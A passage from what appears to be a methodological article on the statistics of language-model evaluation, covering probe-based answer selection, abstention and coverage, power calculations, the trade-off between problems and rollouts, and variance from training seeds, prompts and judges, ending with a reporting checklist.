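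They reduced the number of rollouts with a restart rule, which samples until a rollout scores above 0.95 or 16 attempts have been used. The rule solved 67.5% of the problems with an average of 6.3 rollouts per problem. Dorner and colleagues call such a rule rejection sampling and prove that, for a single question and a concave ROC curve, it is at least as accurate as best-of-K with the same average number of rollouts. The restart rule solved only about two more of the 406 problems than best-of-16 did, so the reduction in rollouts is the more important result. Both the accuracy and the reduction depend on the threshold, which best-of-16 doesn't need.

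### Abstention can gain by skipping hard problems

A system can also use a score to decide when not to answer. Yeung and Ramaswamy report 98.0% accuracy when the probe accepts about half of the cases and 99.2% when it accepts about a third. These figures are far above the 67.0% from selection but aren't comparable to it, because abstention can improve accuracy by choosing which problems to answer.

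On the benchmark whose problems have success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a score that reflects only difficulty can be used to accept the easy half and reject the rest. Accuracy on the accepted half is 90%, compared with 50% overall, even though the score's best-of-K lift is zero.

Difficulty could account for much of the Countdown result in the same way. If solve rates follow the symmetric beta distribution that fits the students' count of mixed problems, answering only the easier half of the problems would raise accuracy from 50% to about 87%. The reported 98.0% is higher, which is consistent with the other evidence that the probe also responds to the individual rollout.

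Abstention also leaves problems unanswered. If the 98.0% refers to one answer on each of 203 problems, about 199 are correct, fewer than the 223 that the model solves by always submitting its first rollout, but wrong answers fall from 183 to about 4. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, so accuracy with abstention is meaningful only alongside coverage, the share of problems that the system answers.

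A fair test compares the score with a simpler one at the same coverage. Kirin found that letting a probe decide when to abstain raised the accuracy of the accepted answers by 4.2 points at 70% coverage. But an early-reasoning probe added nothing measurable to a baseline that used the agreement among several finished answers to the same question.

### Points, percentages and the larger model

The 12.1-point lift is a relative increase of 22%, since 12.1/54.9 = 0.22. It is also a 27% reduction in errors, from 45.1% of problems to 33.0%. All three descriptions are correct, but a reader who sees "22% better accuracy" in a headline could expect an accuracy of 77% instead of 67%. A model that improved from 10% to 12.2% would have the same relative increase with a lift of only 2.2 points.

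For the 1.5B version of the model, the students report a smaller best-of-16 lift of 8.6 points, although the pooled AUROC is almost the same at 0.974. They attribute the smaller lift to higher base accuracy, which is reasonable because a model that solves more problems every time has fewer problems with both right and wrong rollouts to choose between. But they don't report the larger model's baseline accuracy or its ceiling, so readers can't compare how much of the available gain the probe captured at each size.

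The missing baseline also weakens the significance test. On 406 problems, 8.6 points is about 35 problems. If the larger model's baseline is only slightly above 54.9%, there could be as many as 331 discordant problems, which gives a z-score of 1.9, just short of significance at the 5% level. Half as many discordant problems would give a z-score of 2.7. The lift is probably real, since the worst case is as unrealistic here as for the smaller model, but the published figures alone aren't enough to confirm it. The number of problems that selection changed from wrong to right and the number it changed from right to wrong would be enough.

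## Deciding how many problems and rollouts to run, and what to report

Before running an evaluation, an evaluator can calculate the smallest difference it could reliably detect. This helps avoid results too uncertain to interpret, such as the Countdown gain. The calculation covers the noise from problems and rollouts. The prompt wording, the judge and the training run also add noise, which more problems and rollouts do not reduce.

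### The smallest detectable difference

Power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when a real difference of a given size exists. Evaluators usually aim for 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The observed difference must then exceed 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, the observed one would fall short half the time. Adding another 0.84 standard errors raises the success rate to 80%, so the detectable difference is 2.8 standard errors. (The match with the 2.8-point Countdown gain is a coincidence.)

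For two models compared problem by problem, the earlier variance formula gives:

detectable difference = 2.8 × √([w + (vA + vB)/K]/n)

The table uses v = 0.12 for each model and the same two values of w as before.

| Design | If w = 0.0225 | If w = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 problems, 1 rollout each | 6.4 points | 7.2 points |
| 500 problems, 16 rollouts each | 2.4 points | 4.1 points |
| 500 problems, unlimited rollouts | 1.9 points | 3.8 points |
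| 4,000 problems, 2 rollouts each | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |
| 8,000 problems, 1 rollout each | 1.6 points | 1.8 points |

If the true Countdown gain is 2.8 points and w is 0.0225, a paired test on all 16 rollouts had about a 90% chance of detecting it. With one rollout per problem, the chance would have been 23%. The observed gain would also have had to be at least 4.5 points to be significant, so any significant gain would have overstated the true one by 60% or more.

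Miller rearranges the formula to give the number of problems needed to detect a difference δ:

n = 7.85 × [w + (vA + vB)/K]/δ²

With w = 0.0225, detecting 2.8 points takes about 375 problems with 16 rollouts each or 2,630 with one. The standard formula for two separate samples gives about 4,800 problems because it doesn't account for the pairing. Chandrahas provides this formula as the basic power calculation in the evalci library, which also has a simulation that allows for correlated models.

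Miller suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000 problems, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 problems. The example assumes no sampling noise and a w of 1/9, about five times the smaller Countdown value of 0.0225. With that smaller value, 196 problems would be enough, so comparing closely related models may take far fewer problems than comparing unrelated ones.

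### More problems or more rollouts

For a fixed total of N rollouts per model, the variance of the measured gain is (wK + vA + vB)/N. It is lowest when K is 1, because each extra rollout on the same problem takes the place of a new problem. New problems are therefore the better choice for Countdown, since they are very easy to generate with a program.

A within-problem AUROC compares correct and incorrect rollouts on the same problem, so it requires at least two rollouts per problem. Two rollouts on each of 4,000 problems would be a good compromise for Countdown. The detectable difference rises only from 1.6 to 1.7 points, and about 960 problems would have one correct and one incorrect rollout. Measuring best-of-16 selection still takes 16 rollouts per problem, but an evaluator could sample 16 on a few hundred problems and one or two on the rest.

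Running more rollouts is better when new problems are unavailable or expensive. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, has only 164 problems. Wang estimates that two typical models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired test with one rollout per problem. Pairing reduces this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many rollouts reduces it to between 2 and 4. A difference must be about 40% larger than these thresholds to be detected with 80% power.

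Extra rollouts can make up for a shortage of problems only up to a point. With 100 agent tasks and w = 0.0225, the detectable difference is 14 points with one rollout per task and 4.2 points with unlimited rollouts. Once K reaches (vA + vB)/w, rollouts and the choice of problems contribute equal variance, and further rollouts can reduce the standard error by at most 29%. For the Countdown models, this happens at about 11 rollouts for the smaller w and 3 for the larger.

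Costs fall between these extremes for many evaluations. Suppose adding a problem costs c times as much as adding one rollout from each model, not counting the rollouts on the new problem. For a fixed budget, the best number of rollouts is:

K = √(c × (vA + vB)/w)

With w = 0.0225, this gives about 3 rollouts if c is 1 and 33 if c is 100. A task that takes an expert a day to write therefore justifies many rollouts, unless each rollout is an expensive agent run.

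Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise. In Miller's example, a true-or-false test has success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 0, each probability becomes 0 or 1, so the variance between problems triples from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance of a single rollout at the original temperature, and averaging several rollouts per problem can no longer reduce it. If the model answers immediately without reasoning, the evaluator can record the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, which removes the sampling noise without changing the model's behaviour.

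### Estimating w and v from a pilot

A pilot needs at least two rollouts per problem from each model, on problems like those in the planned evaluation:

1. For each model and problem, let s be the share of correct rollouts. Calculate s(1 − s) × K/(K − 1) and average over problems to get v.
2. Subtract (vA + vB)/K from the variance of the per-problem differences, as described earlier, to get w.

The factor K/(K − 1) corrects for estimating s from the same few rollouts. With two rollouts, s(1 − s) is on average half the true p(1 − p). Miller's version omits the subtraction in step 2 and assumes that K is large.

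A small pilot can give a negative estimate of w, which is impossible for a variance. In the earlier invented example with six problems and four rollouts, v is 0.14 for model A and 0.19 for model B. The variance of the differences is 0.042, and subtracting 0.083 for rollout noise gives a w of −0.042. If the differences roughly follow a bell curve and the true w is 0.0225, a pilot with 100 problems would estimate w with a standard error of about 0.005 using 16 rollouts per problem, or about 0.012 using four. It is safer to plan with a value above the estimate, since a w that is too low leads to too few problems.

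Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested how well a pilot with 30 of 150 items and three of five prompt wordings predicts the precision of the full study. The predicted variance was within 6% of the full study's for one scoring method and about 25% too low for the other. The pilot ranked the sources of noise correctly for both methods. It was a subset of the full data, so an independent pilot might do worse.

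### Five levels of replication

An evaluation can repeat more than problems and rollouts.

| Level | What changes in a repeat | Number in the Countdown comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | The sampled answer | 16 per problem |
| Problem | The integers and the target | 500 |
| Prompt wording | The phrasing of the instructions | 1 |
| Judge | The model or person marking the answer | None, since a program checks the equation |
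| Training run | The random choices made in training | 1 per method |

Each level contributes its own variance, divided by the number of units sampled at that level. If a level has only one unit, its full variance remains in the result and can't be estimated from the data. This matters for a claim that one training method is better than another, but not for a claim about one particular model with one particular prompt.

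### Training runs

Two training runs that differ only in their seed use the problems in a different order and sample different answers, so they produce different models. If the accuracy of such models has a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two methods trained once each has a standard deviation of 1.4 points from training randomness alone, however many rollouts the evaluator samples.

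Recent measurements often find a standard deviation of 0.2 to 1 point. *WinDOM* (2026), for example, trained a small model to find items on a screen. Its three reinforcement learning runs started from the same checkpoint and differed only in their seed, and the evaluation involved no random sampling. The highest and lowest runs differed in accuracy by 0.4 to 0.9 points, depending on the test. For programming, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports standard deviations of at most about 0.5 points for models with 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with 7 billion.

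Scores on some tasks vary much more between runs. In *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), a study of agents that process information as it arrives, the standard deviation across three runs ranged from 5 to 12 points, depending on the task. The best run scored 72%, 80% and 80%, compared with averages of 64%, 73% and 72%. The study reports the averages, but reporting only the best run would have overstated the method's accuracy by 7 or 8 points.

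If w is 0.0225, the paired standard error of the Countdown gain is 0.87 points. A seed standard deviation of 0.5 points would raise the standard error to 1.1 points and give a p-value of 0.01. A seed standard deviation of 1 point would raise it to 1.7 points and give a p-value of 0.09. The detectable difference would then be 4.6 points, compared with 2.4 without seed variation.

If the budget allows more training runs, it is better to spread the rollouts over several of them. With a seed standard deviation of 1 point, an evaluator with five runs per method and three rollouts per problem from each run could detect a difference of about 3.0 points. That takes 15 rollouts per problem for each method, one fewer than a single run with 16. The true detectable difference would be somewhat larger because the evaluator must estimate the seed variance from only five runs per method.

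#### Separating training noise from evaluation noise

Differences between runs also include noise from sampling the answers. Even if all Countdown runs produced equally accurate models, measured accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.4 points with 500 problems and 16 rollouts each. The effect is larger on small tests. In *SD-Search* (2026), which trained models to use a search engine, the standard deviation over five seeds was 0.6 to 1.0 points on tests with more than 3,000 questions and 2.2 to 2.8 points on a test with 125. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) found differences of about 2 points between similar training runs and attributed most of the variation on individual benchmarks to evaluation noise.

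Repeating only the evaluation measures how much one trained model's score varies between rounds of answers. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) reports 54.2% ± 6.4 on a competition maths test, where the ± is the standard deviation over four such rounds. The paper states that this is not variation between training runs, but a reader who saw only the number could easily mistake it for that.

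#### What two or three seeds can establish

Three runs give a very rough estimate of seed variance. If the results are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the standard deviation extends from about half the measured value to more than six times it. In *PRIOR* (2026), three runs from one starting model had a standard deviation of 0.19 points and three from another had 1.08. A standard test for equal variances gives a p-value of about 0.06, so even this large a gap is not strong evidence that the two differ in stability.

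Using the same seeds for both methods can make the measured difference between them less noisy. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared VEPO with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against others to the same problem. On the smaller of two models, VEPO's gains over GRPO with three shared seeds were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. Their standard deviation is 0.17 points, compared with about 0.76 if the two methods' results were unrelated. Three pairs are too few to show that shared seeds usually help this much, but the consistent gains make it unlikely that one lucky run explains the result.

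Another variant of GRPO was less consistent. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) reports differences in pass@1 of −0.1, 1.0 and −0.5 points for three seeds. The main experiment used the seed with the 1.0-point gain, but the average difference was only 0.1 points. The method's gain in pass@256 ranged from 2.3 to 4.4 points across the three seeds.

An effect that is significant within each run may still not hold across seeds. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how much a model's behaviour depended on its reasoning after reinforcement learning for accuracy. The effect was significant in all three runs, but its direction varied with the seed (0.046, −0.070 and 0.110).

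Pooling questions from several training runs also doesn't make up for having too few runs. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) reports training an image-and-text model with two seeds and getting p-values of 0.0007 and 0.09 for the same change. Combining the 21,342 question records from both seeds gave a p-value of 0.0003, but that test treats the questions as independent units when there were only two training runs per method. The paper acknowledges that two seeds give an indication of the variation between runs but don't establish its distribution.

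Evaluators should measure seed variance before testing small changes to a method. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) recommends this order after finding that changing the seed affected a fine-tuned model's accuracy more than any tested change to its data or training recipe.

### Prompt wording and judges

Rerunning a model with the same prompt and judge can show that single runs are unreliable, but it can't show how much the results depend on the choice of prompt or judge. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) had GPT-4o answer 41 data science questions 100 times each. On some of the harder types of question, correct and failed answers were almost equally common, so a single run was unreliable. Averaging the 100 runs would largely remove this noise, but the result would still apply only to the prompt wording used.

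In Messing's simulations, confidence intervals that accounted only for the limited number of items contained the true value 42% of the time on small tests and 7% on large ones. Coverage was lower on large tests because the intervals were narrower, while the error from using one prompt and one judge stayed the same. With three prompts and three judges, and an analysis that accounted for both, coverage rose to about 85%. The variances in the simulations came from rating political ideology, which depends heavily on judgement, so the figures don't apply to a test like Countdown.

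Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, credits Messing with finding that typical standard errors are 40% to 60% too small. The abstract and discussion of Messing's April 2026 version don't give this range, and how much too small the standard errors are depends on the task. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with known answers, intervals that ignored prompt wording still contained the true accuracy 91% to 93% of the time.

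The largest source of noise also differs between tasks. In Messing's safety test, three models judged 141 items, and disagreement about which items were safe accounted for 44% of the variance, while prompt wording accounted for about 4%. Kaplan tested whether fine-tuning made models less safe and found that most of the noise came from the tested model, so adding questions would help more than improving the judge.

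Prompt effects depend on how much the prompts differ. Messing used close paraphrases written by a language model and considers the estimates a lower bound. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts that ranged from small rewordings to different strategies. The prompt explained 36% of the variance in the originality of the answers but only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas.

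When an evaluator compares two models, any effect that a prompt has equally on both cancels out. The tendency of some prompts to suit one model more than the other does not cancel. It accounted for 12% of the variance in originality, and an evaluator can estimate it by repeating the comparison with several wordings. Kaplan points out that a judge's biases likewise cancel if they affect the model equally before and after fine-tuning.

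Kaplan also compares two independent samples from the same model, which should differ only by chance. This is useful for catching errors in an evaluation, but it wouldn't reveal when per-rollout pooling is overconfident, because w is 0 for two samples from the same model.

### What a report must state

Readers can check most of the analyses in an evaluation if it reports the following:

| What to state | Mistake it exposes |
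|---|---|
| Number of problems before and after each filter | Comparing results from different sets, or removing problems that favour one side |
| Rollouts per problem | Presenting the total number of rollouts as the sample size |
| Number of mixed-outcome problems | Basing a within-problem AUROC on very few problems |
| Discordant problems in each direction | Mistaking a win rate for a gain in accuracy |
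| Unit resampled or treated as independent | Counting repeated rollouts as new evidence |
| Paired or unpaired test | Missing a real gain by ignoring that both models answered the same problems |
| One-sided or two-sided test | Reading a one-sided p-value as if it were two-sided |
| Baseline, including its problems and scoring rule | Inflating a lift with a weak or mismatched baseline |
| Number of training runs, prompts and judges | Presenting a result about one model as a result about a method |
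| Analyses fixed in advance | Presenting the best of several analyses as the only one |

Yeung and Ramaswamy report the number of rollouts per problem and give results for both units of analysis, but they don't say which test produced their p-value of 0.18. A file with one row per problem, giving each model's number of correct rollouts, would let readers run the paired test themselves.

If a test finds no significant difference, the report should also give the confidence interval or the detectable difference, so that readers can tell how large a difference the test could have missed.

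Fixing the analysis in advance includes fixing small decisions about how to process the data. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) rechecked a ranking of eight models that was based on how consistently they extracted the structure of a prompt. Some prompts appeared in more than one round of measurements, and two reasonable rules for choosing between the duplicates gave different results for four models and moved the overall figure by 7 points. An evaluator who discovers such a choice only after seeing the data can report the result under both rules to show how much it depends on the choice.

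Sarkar also recommends publishing the raw outputs and the measurement date. Within ten weeks, the provider had withdrawn four of the eight models, so nobody could repeat the original study in full.
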